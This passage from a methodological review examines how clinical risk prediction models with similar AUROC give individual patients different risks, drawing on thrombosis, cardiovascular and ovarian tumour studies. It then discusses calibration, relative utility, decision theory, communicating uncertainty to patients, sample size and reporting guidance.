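The heart attack experiments varied the training patients or the random seed. Other studies kept the patients the same and varied the algorithm or the modelling decisions. The resulting models also gave the same patient different risks, often different enough to change the treatment. Some of these differences come from miscalibration, which recalibration can largely remove, but the rest remain between well-calibrated models.

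### Five models for one group of thrombosis patients

*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared models for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. A missed clot can travel to the lungs and kill the patient. The data came from eight diagnostic studies of 6,087 patients with suspicious leg symptoms. Ultrasound scans found a clot in 1,146 of them (19%).

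All the models used the same six predictors: age, sex, active cancer, an earlier thrombosis, whether another diagnosis was at least as likely, and the result of a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment that dissolving clots release. The researchers trained an ordinary logistic regression, a ridge regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a small neural network. They filled in missing data once and used the same values for every model, so differences in handling missing data could not cause the models to disagree.

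The standard sample size calculation for six predictors gave a minimum of 266 patients, so sampling variation should have had little effect on the regressions. But the researchers scored each model on its own training data, which tends to make flexible methods look better than they are and guarantees weak calibration for the ordinary regression.

AUROC was 0.84 for the ordinary regression, the ridge regression and the neural network, 0.82 for the support vector machine and 0.81 for the random forest. The calibration plots differed more. Yusufujiang and colleagues judged calibration good for the ordinary regression and the neural network. The ridge regression slightly underestimated risk in high-risk patients, and the support vector machine and random forest were clearly miscalibrated.

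The decision threshold was 0.02, meaning that a doctor accepts up to 49 unnecessary referrals for further tests to find one clot. Patient 195, one of ten chosen at random, had a predicted risk of 0.011 from the ordinary regression, 0.012 from the neural network and 0.028 from the ridge regression. These three models all had an AUROC of 0.84, but only the ridge regression put the patient above the threshold for tests. The random forest gave a risk of 0.00 and the support vector machine 0.10. For patient 1142, the risks ranged from 0.03 (random forest) to 0.37 (neural network), but all five were above the threshold.

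### Relative utility at a threshold of 0.02

The published sensitivities and specificities are enough to calculate RU. The threshold is far below the prevalence, so the default is to test everyone, and each missed clot cancels 49 spared referrals:

| Model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | RU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.31 | about 0.08 |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
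| Neural network | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 | unreliable figures |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | about −1.3 |

The ridge regression and the support vector machine put every patient above the threshold. A doctor who followed either would test everyone, as a doctor without a model would, so both have an RU of 0 despite their AUROCs. The ordinary regression has a small positive RU, somewhere between about 0.02 and 0.14. It can't be calculated more exactly because the model's sensitivity is published to only two decimals.

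The random forest missed about 218 clots, which makes it much worse than testing everyone. This is probably because it calculates risk as the share of its 1,000 trees that vote for thrombosis. If 5% of a group of similar patients have a clot, nearly every tree may vote against thrombosis, so the predicted risk is close to 0 instead of 0.05.

The ordinary regression put about 1,555 patients, a quarter of the total, below the threshold, while the ridge regression put none below it. The two models had the same AUROC but led to opposite recommendations for these patients. The cause is a very small miscalibration. About 1.5% of the 1,555 patients had a clot, but the ridge regression predicted a risk of at least 0.02 for all of them. An error of about one percentage point is hard to see on a calibration plot that runs from 0 to 1. Even if the ridge regression had predicted a risk of 0.028 for all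 these patients, as it did for patient 195, the error would have added only about 0.00004 to the raw ECI.

The tuning procedure may explain the error. Yusufujiang and colleagues chose each model's settings to maximise AUROC. A ridge penalty that is too strong pulls the predicted risks towards the average but hardly changes how patients are ranked, so a weaker penalty would barely have raised AUROC. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* compared models tuned for AUROC with models tuned for other scores. In many of these comparisons, the two models gave individual patients clearly different risks, although they usually classified more than 70% of patients the same way.

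### A result that doesn't fit

The neural network's row in the table is inconsistent with its good calibration. With a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.75, the network would have given about 3,912 patients a predicted risk below 0.02, and 206 of them (5.3%) had a clot. If its predicted risks matched the observed rates, fewer than 2% would have had one. Its relative utility would also be about −1.3, but a model with moderate calibration can't do worse than the default strategy.

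The D-dimer results make the row look even less plausible. Only 3,114 patients tested negative, and 3.2% of them had a clot. A group of 3,912 low-risk patients would have to include at least 798 who tested positive, and 35% of all patients who tested positive had a clot. The figures would make more sense at a much higher cut-off than 0.02, but the article doesn't mention one. Without an explanation, the row can't support any conclusion about the network.

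Yusufujiang and colleagues' main claim is that even models with similar AUROCs and good calibration led to different decisions, and they cite the two regressions and the neural network. Without the network's row, the evidence is mainly the gap between the two regressions, which a slight recalibration of the ridge regression would mostly close. The ordinary regression and the network, which had the best calibration, gave almost identical risks to patients 195 and 1142. The article describes the two models' risks as highly correlated and their decisions as frequently the same. This is unsurprising because five of the six predictors are yes-or-no answers, which leaves a flexible algorithm few extra patterns to find.

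### Adding information to a cardiovascular model

Two studies of English general practice used about 600 times as many patients, which almost eliminates estimation uncertainty. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, analysed the records of 3,855,660 people aged 25 to 84 at 392 practices. None had cardiovascular disease or a history of statin treatment at the start.

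The researchers first built a model with the predictors of QRISK2, the calculator that English guidelines recommended at the time. Those guidelines made people eligible for a statin if their ten-year risk was 10% or more. The researchers then added information step by step and compared the predicted risks for 200,000 women and 200,000 men whom they had left out of the training data. The results for women were:

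| Model | What it adds | Harrell's C | Risks of women at 9–10% in model A | Women at 10–11% in model A who fell below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | QRISK2 predictors | 0.86 | | |
| B | Further predictors from QRISK3 | 0.87 | 8.0–13.5% | 43% |
| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, thickened heart muscle, frequent health records or prescriptions | 0.87 | 7.7–16.1% | 54% |
| D | Calendar date of entry | 0.87 | 4.9–15.0% | 52% |
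| E | Region of England | 0.87 | 4.6–15.5% | 55% |
| F | Model E, with missing measurements filled in differently | 0.87 | 4.4–16.3% | 57% |

Harrell's C, a version of AUROC for events that happen over time, rose by only 0.01 in women and in men, from 0.84 to 0.85. The ranges in the table include 95% of the women. For the same women, the confidence interval from model A averaged 9.1% to 9.9%, so it covered only a small part of the variation.

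Most people's predicted risk was far from the 10% threshold, so a smaller share crossed it overall. When model F replaced model A, 13% of both women and men above the threshold fell below it, and 1% to 2% of those below it rose above it. In total, about 3% of the women and 4% of the men crossed the threshold.

Much of this disagreement could exist even if neither model were wrong, because model C uses more information than model A and so puts each person in a different reference class. In the calibration check that Pate and colleagues published for model B, the average predicted risk was within half a percentage point of the observed risk in each tenth of the women, and within 1.3 points in each tenth of the men.

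Some group scores rose slightly as the models gained predictors. In women, for example, one measure of explained variation rose from 0.58 to 0.61. Pate and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to overfitting, but this is doubtful because they calculated the measure on held-out patients, where overfitting lowers scores. The models were trained on millions of patients, so the extra predictors probably added some real information.

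### A falling rate of disease

The calendar date has a different effect, because it makes model A systematically wrong for recent patients. The rate of cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% a year over the study period, and the QRISK models did not account for this trend. After ten years of this decline, the yearly rate is about two-thirds of what it was, so a ten-year risk of 14% becomes about 9.5%.

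Pate and colleagues applied models A and F to people registered with a practice on 1 January 2016. Of those with a risk above 10% in model A, 64% of the women and 52% of the men had a risk below 10% in model F. Across England, that would be 3.8 million of the 6.7 million people eligible for a statin under model A.

All these people have the same date, so correcting for the trend lowers everyone's predicted risk but leaves their order unchanged. AUROC therefore can't detect the problem. Comparing the average predicted risk with the observed event rate would, but only after follow-up. The study's data ended in December 2015, so the figure of 3.8 million depends on a forecast that the lower rates will last.

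The cause of the decline is also uncertain. The rate fell by about 6% a year even among statin users, so growing use of statins may not explain it. Pate and colleagues call for more work on whether changes in how practices record data played a part.

### Nineteen techniques and patients who leave

*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) varied the algorithm instead. The study used records of 3.66 million people from 391 English practices to compare 19 techniques, including QRISK3, several other statistical models and 12 families of machine learning models. Almost all of them used the same predictors as QRISK3. The researchers trained models from each machine learning family on 100 samples, so some of the variation in the results comes from differences between training samples.

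All the models had an AUROC of about 0.87. Their predictions for people whose QRISK3 risk was about 10% (9.5% to 10.5%) were nevertheless very different:

| Model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.2–5.8% |
| Neural network | 2.4–7.2% |
| Random forest | 2.9–9.2% |

QRISK3 predicted a risk above the 7.5% treatment threshold for 223,815 people in the test data. With another model, 57.8% of them would fall below the threshold, and 13.6% of the other 691,664 people would move above it. The 57.8% is similar to Pate and colleagues' figure for 2016, but the main cause is different.

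Every range in the table lies below the QRISK3 risk, which points to miscalibration. Many people have censored records because they leave their practice before ten years have passed. QRISK3 and other survival models count these people only for the time they were observed. Most of the machine learning models, and ordinary logistic regression, treat them as if they had completed ten years without disease. Tjeerd van Staa, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Manchester's *‘Revolutionary’ algorithms underestimate risk to patients* that these algorithms treat even a few months of registration as ten years of data.

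Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of a first heart attack or stroke every year, which gives a ten-year risk of 9.6%. Half of them leave the practice after one year. The practice records about 48 events among those who stay and 5 among those who leave, so a model that ignores censoring predicts a ten-year risk of 5.3%. If people at high and low risk are equally likely to leave, this error hardly changes the ranking, so AUROC stays high.

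Li and colleagues describe the models as similarly calibrated because all had Brier scores of about 0.03. But the Brier score is small for almost any model of a rare event, so it's a poor test of calibration here. Their calibration curves that accounted for censoring showed that the models that ignored it predicted risks well below those observed. The 19 techniques were therefore not all equally good, and much of the reclassification is due to miscalibration that a proper check would catch.

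Correcting the average level of the predictions would not remove all the disagreement. Among people to whom QRISK3 gave nearly the same risk, the random forest's highest risk in the range is about three times its lowest, and multiplying every risk by the same factor would leave that ratio unchanged. Some of the spread could still come from censoring, because younger people leave their practices more often and the error is probably larger for them.

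The researchers also repeated the comparison on 450,000 people with no censored records. The predicted risks changed, but they varied as much between models as before. This is better evidence that some disagreement has causes other than censoring, such as the different default settings of software packages. The same type of algorithm gave different individual risks when the researchers fitted it with a different package.

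### Ovarian tumour models tested on new patients

Ledger and colleagues' *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy* allows a cleaner comparison, because it reports all the necessary scores for patients who were not in the training data. The researchers trained six algorithms on the 5,909 women from the ADNEX development data and tested them on 3,199 others, of whom 38% had a malignant tumour. The results for the models that included CA-125 were:

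| Algorithm | AUROC | ECI (rescaled) | RU at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.060 | 0.37 |
| Ridge regression | 0.90 | 0.113 | 0.34 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.014 | 0.45 |
| XGBoost | 0.92 | 0.017 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.37 |
| Support vector machine | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.37 |

(The RU values are approximate. They come from the published net share of patients whom each model spares an unnecessary referral, divided by the share with a benign tumour.)

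The support vector machine had by far the worst ECI but about the same RU as logistic regression. A hospital that compared only RU at this threshold would not notice that the support vector machine's predicted risks were much less accurate.

For 29% of the women, the highest and lowest of the six estimated probabilities of a benign tumour differed by at least 0.2. One of the six models was the badly calibrated support vector machine. The pair of models that disagreed on 30% of decisions also included a support vector machine, a version without CA-125 whose ECI averaged 0.227 over the five tumour categories, so miscalibration probably explains much of their disagreement.

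XGBoost and the neural network disagreed about only 3% of decisions, and they had the same AUROC and fairly low ECIs. Both models used the same predictors and training patients, so 3% is a better estimate than 30% of how often the choice between two good algorithms changes the decision. But the 3% comes from the most favourable pair, and other well-calibrated pairs may have disagreed more.

The amount of disagreement found also depends on how many models are compared. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found a gap between a random forest and a logistic regression in 5.7% of patient subgroups. The share rose to 42.4% when a gap between any two of five models counted, but some of the five did not meet the study's own standard for near-equal performance. The 29% in the ovarian study comes from a similar comparison, between the highest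 and lowest of six estimates for each woman. In the 2026 study, the subgroups with the most disagreement also differed between parts of the data (the rank correlation was 0.03), so a single comparison may not identify the patients most at risk of conflicting advice.

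## Whether a model with unstable individual predictions should be used

Researchers who agree that individual predictions are unstable disagree about how much this should count against a model. The answer matters most to patients near a decision threshold. In a 2025 article on the uncertainty of risk estimates, Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 0.05 or higher. A logistic regression gives him a risk of 0.051, just above his threshold. Bootstrapping the model gives him risks with a mean of 0.047 and a median of 0.043. If those risks are roughly bell-shaped on the log-odds scale, their 95% range is about 0.02 to 0.09, and about a third of them are 0.05 or higher.

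### Benefit to the population as a sufficient reason

Barreñada and colleagues would let this man and his doctor use the model. They hold that clinical utility in the population is enough to justify relying on a model, even if another model with the same utility would recommend the opposite treatment for some patients.

The best argument for this view is that relative utility already includes the harm from every wrong decision, whatever caused it. A model that beats the default strategy does so despite its unstable predictions. Rejecting it because it does badly for some patients would mean using the default strategy for everyone. In the ADNEX validation, all 894 women would have advanced surgery.

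Riley and colleagues similarly argue in their article on the multiverse of models that prescribing statins to people with a predicted risk above 10% may reduce cardiovascular disease across the UK even if many individual risks are unstable. They add that some models have a different purpose. For example, a club that predicts injuries in elite athletes wants the best result for each player, so a better average across the sport is not enough.

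Barreñada and colleagues add the condition that predictions should "inform, not dictate" care. A predicted risk always describes a group, so they argue that only the conversation between doctor and patient can be personal. The man's doctor would tell him that his risk is close to the level at which he wants a biopsy and that the model can't be more precise. The decision would then depend on his age, health and feelings about the procedure. According to Pate and colleagues, English guidance on cardiovascular risk scores similarly stresses that the scores are approximate for any one patient and that doctors should interpret them alongside clinical judgement.

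The argument from population benefit depends on doctors following the model's recommendations, because researchers calculate relative utility as if every patient at or above the risk threshold is treated and nobody else is. When doctors depart from the recommendations, the published figure no longer describes what happens to their patients. Their decisions might be better than the recommendations, because they have information the model doesn't use, or might cancel the model's benefit. Finding out which requires a study of decisions and outcomes in practice.

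### Reliability as a criterion for choosing a model

Miller and Blume (2026) retrained models on GUSTO-I with new random seeds. Their paper, *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, argues that individual-level reliability should be a primary criterion for choosing between models of comparable accuracy. If a neural network predicts no better than a logistic regression, patients get no benefit in return for its less stable risk estimates.

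Miller and Blume describe the instability as "procedural arbitrariness", in which the random starting weights determine a patient's eligibility for treatment as much as the clinical data do. Their results don't support a claim that strong, since new seeds caused much less variation than new samples when training data were scarce. The recommendation to choose the steadier of two equally good models doesn't depend on the claim, because that choice sacrifices no performance.

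In their multiverse article, Riley and colleagues give the same advice but require the two models to have similar clinical utility as well as similar AUROC. The extra condition matters because neither AUROC nor stability shows that a model is useful.

The two positions conflict only when the steadier model is also the less useful one. In that case, Barreñada and colleagues' reasoning favours the more useful model. Miller and Blume want practitioners to weigh the gain in accuracy against the loss of consistency, and say the balance depends on the task. Consistency may matter more in routine screening, while a flexible model's ability to capture complex patterns may matter more in difficult cases.

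Miller and Blume's advice is more for the man's hospital than for him. Before adopting a model, the hospital would check how much predicted risks vary when the model is retrained, how often decisions change, which patient groups are worst affected, and which modelling choices cause the instability.

### The argument that only the average risk matters

Decision theory offers a reason to ignore the range of risks altogether. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, derive it from the threshold reasoning that Pauker and Kassirer introduced to medicine. For a patient with risk p and a decision threshold t, the net benefit of treating instead of not treating is

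(p − t) / (1 − t)

Net benefit is linear in the risk p, so if p is uncertain, the average net benefit equals the net benefit at the average p, and the spread of p has no effect. The best choice is to treat when the average risk is at or above the threshold.

For the man, the formula gives (0.047 − 0.05)/0.95, or about −0.003, so he should not have the biopsy. The answer would be the same whether his possible risks ran from 0.046 to 0.048 or from 0 to 0.5, as long as they averaged 0.047.

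Vickers and colleagues rely on the same principle in the dispute over confidence intervals for net benefit. They argue that uncertainty may justify more research but not delaying a decision.

One reply, in Riley and colleagues' 2025 article, is that the best estimate itself depends on the uncertainty. The man's predicted probability is 0.051 under the ordinary formula, so he would have a biopsy, but 0.047 when averaged over the bootstrap models, so he would not. The two estimates differ partly because the conversion from log-odds to probability is curved, so an average of probabilities isn't the probability at the average weights.

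Sadatsafavi and Riley show that averaging over the uncertainty in a logistic regression's weights moves a risk towards 0.5. By their method, with about the same spread, the man's risk would rise from 0.051 to roughly 0.055. The bootstrap average was lower instead, probably because models fitted to bootstrap samples overfit and give more extreme risks. Two reasonable ways of averaging therefore put him on opposite sides of his threshold. This is a problem because the theory is to act on the average risk, but it doesn't specify how to calculate that average. For this man, though, the wrong choice would lose no more than about 0.005 in net benefit by either estimate.

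The average is also incomplete because bootstrapping one model covers only estimation uncertainty. Under the theory, the average should account for model and applicability uncertainty too, which is rarely possible with a single study.

Even if the average were right, the range would matter whenever the decision can wait. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* explains that uncertainty can hide the best decision, and it measures the resulting loss in net benefit. On the assumptions above, learning the exact cancer rate among men like this one would raise his net benefit by about 0.006 on average. That would justify an extra test only if his doctor would accept about 160 such tests to find one more cancer. A scan could help more because it would add new information about his own prostate. Riley and colleagues' 2025 article suggests a simpler check, the share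 of a patient's possible risks on each side of the threshold. It gives 60/40 as a split that might justify seeking more information, and his is about 65/35.

### Treatment that depends on an arbitrary choice

Another objection is that using such a model can be unfair to the individual. Machine learning researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for equally accurate models that give the same person different predictions. Lockfisch and colleagues, who found such disagreement in medical images, argue that a patient's treatment may then depend on which model the hospital happened to choose instead of on anything about the patient. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, summarises the wider literature's objections that such decisions are hard to justify on their merits and that individuals bear the consequences of the arbitrary choice.

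The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman disagree in part. As Lockfisch and colleagues report their view, an isolated arbitrary decision isn't wrong in itself unless some other right requires decisions to be non-arbitrary. Using different models can even help, because if every institution used the same one, the same people would lose out everywhere. Lockfisch and colleagues reply that patients do have such rights, to informed consent and to consistent, evidence-based treatment, but they leave open how far those rights extend.

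The objection to unstable predictions is strongest when a hospital could easily make them more stable, for instance by averaging several models. It is weaker as a reason to use no model, because doctors' unaided judgements also differ. Treating everyone would be consistent, but patients as a group would lose the benefit that relative utility measures.

Two recent papers question how large the problem is in practice. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that many distinct models can perform equally well and still mostly agree, so the arbitrariness may be far milder than a worst-case analysis suggests. It proposes looking at where the disagreement falls relative to the threshold, and perhaps resolving doubtful cases in favour of the person concerned. That rule is harder to apply in medicine, because a defendant clearly benefits from leniency,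 but an unnecessary biopsy and a missed cancer both harm a patient, and the threshold is already the point where the two harms balance. The admissions paper notes that researchers have generally not tested whether differences between models change the decisions of the people who use them.

### What to tell the patient

Riley and colleagues (2025) recommend that every clinical prediction model should indicate how uncertain its predictions are. Most of their reasons concern people other than the patient. Reviewers and guideline bodies need to know how strong the evidence behind a model is, and a hospital needs to know whether the model's predictions are much less certain for some groups.

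They don't recommend showing patients the uncertainty by default. A risk of 0.3 already means 30 of 100 similar people will have the event and nobody knows which 30. An interval around it adds a second kind of uncertainty, which some patients may find confusing or distressing. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution for this reason.

The patients and relatives the researchers consulted generally wanted the information. One, from a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable that figure could have been. This person said it was "ethically mandatory" to tell patients about the uncertainty in a model, but accepted that some would not want to know, especially if only one treatment was available.

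Patients can also respond differently to the same interval. Riley and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer risk of 0.005 with an interval from 0.001 to 0.10. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy. A healthy 40-year-old might worry about the upper end and ask for more information. This fits the decision-theory argument, because the younger man uses the interval to decide whether to find out more.

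Doctors currently say little about this kind of uncertainty. According to *Disclosure of uncertainty in clinical practice and patients’ perceptions thereof*, oncologists conveyed uncertainty in only half of consultations, and when they did, they mainly meant that nobody can know what will happen to a particular patient. The man with a risk of 0.051 could reasonably also be told that his risk is close to his own threshold and that a slightly different model might have advised against the biopsy.

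### More patients and better sample size calculations

The most direct remedy is a larger training sample. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, extend the standard sample size calculation to individual predictions. For a logistic regression,

variance of a patient's log-odds = c / n

where n is the number of training patients and c depends on the patient's predictor values and on how common similar patients are. Given a plausible model and the mix of patients, researchers can calculate c before collecting any data.

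Their example is a model for foot ulcers in people with diabetes. It has three yes-or-no predictors, and 5.9% of people have the event.

| Aim | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Correct average risk and little overfitting | 453 |
| A 95% interval no wider than 0.15 for people with a risk of 0.13 | 1,224 |
| A 95% interval no wider than 0.10 for everyone | 9,126 |

The last figure is so high because of people with all three risk factors, who have a risk of 0.49 and make up about 2% of the population. Their predictions don't need to be that precise for the decision. At a threshold of 0.06, Riley, Collins and colleagues consider 453 patients enough, because the people with wide intervals are far above the threshold.

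At a threshold of 0.20, they suggest 1,224 training patients. People whose only risk factor is an earlier ulcer or amputation have a risk of 0.13. With 453 training patients, the interval for their risk runs from about 0.05 to 0.30, and about 18% of models would put them above the threshold. With 1,224, the interval narrows to about 0.08 to 0.23, and the share of models falls to about 7%.

The calculation can also show, before anyone builds a model, that predictions would be less precise for some groups of patients than for others. For a kidney injury model trained on 795 intensive care patients, the expected interval was 0.13 wide on average for white patients, 0.24 for Black patients and 0.35 for Asian patients.

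No realistic sample is large enough to make the decision certain for people very close to the threshold. The formula also covers only estimation uncertainty in a regression, and Barreñada and colleagues note that machine learning lacks comparable methods.

### Effective sample size and abstaining

Thomassen and colleagues proposed another measure in 2024, the effective sample size of a prediction. It is the number of patients identical to the one being assessed whose observed event rate would be as precise as the model's estimate. For a predicted risk p with standard error s, it is p(1 − p)/s². A doctor may find "this estimate is as reliable as a study of 15 people like you" easier to explain than an interval.

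Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that models give no prediction when the effective sample size is below 10. This limit is lenient because, at a risk of 0.10, an effective sample size of 10 gives a standard error of about 0.095, so the true rate could easily be near 0 or above 0.25. The rule would not flag the prediction for the man considering a biopsy, whose effective sample size is roughly 100, even though about a third of the models disagree with the rest.

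Lockfisch and colleagues tested a stricter rule, in which a group of two, five or ten networks gave a diagnosis only when all of them agreed. On most of their image datasets, two such groups contradicted each other less often than two single networks did, and the groups' diagnoses were more accurate. However, more patients received no diagnosis. The rule also can't detect errors that all the networks share, and these remained common in chest X-rays.

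Ten bootstrap models would all agree about the man only about once in 70 times, so this rule would almost always leave him without a prediction. That helps if an expert or a further test is available. Otherwise, his doctor still has to choose, with less information.

### Averaging models and standardising measurements

Averaging over many possible models can improve decisions as well as reduce instability. Sadatsafavi and Riley repeatedly drew small training sets from GUSTO-I and compared ordinary logistic regression predictions with predictions averaged over the uncertainty in the weights. With 250 training patients and a threshold of 0.02, the ordinary predictions were worse than the default strategy and the averaged ones were better. Ordinary regression would have needed about 520 patients to match the averaged predictions. The advantage of averaging was smaller for regressions that already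 limited overfitting, and it shrank as the samples grew.

Averaging models can't make up for too few training patients. Averaging different types of model accounts for some of the uncertainty about which type is best, but it can't correct for an unrecorded predictor or for a hospital whose patients differ from those in the data.

Barreñada and colleagues recommend other steps to address those problems. Shared definitions, such as the standard terms for describing ovarian tumours on ultrasound, reduce differences in measurement and are easier to apply in prospective studies. The researchers put data quality ahead of quantity because a huge dataset with inconsistent records can add more uncertainty than it removes. Populations still differ even when everyone measures in the same way. Studies at several hospitals can show how large these differences are, and local updating can adjust a model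 to its patients.

### What reporting guidance requires

The main reporting guideline for prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024. Shortly before it appeared, Riley and colleagues wrote in their multiverse article that it would include recommendations for reporting "any assessment" of model instability. That wording covers checks that researchers choose to run but doesn't require them to run one. The guideline also recommends justifying the sample size, which many studies don't do.

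In 2025, Riley and colleagues asked developers to publish what others need to calculate the uncertainty of a new patient's prediction, such as the full set of bootstrap models or the variances and covariances of the weights. They also proposed that reviewers rate a model with very uncertain predictions as at high risk of bias, especially if it lacks good external validation. In 2026, Miller and Blume were still calling for stability checks to become a routine part of validation.
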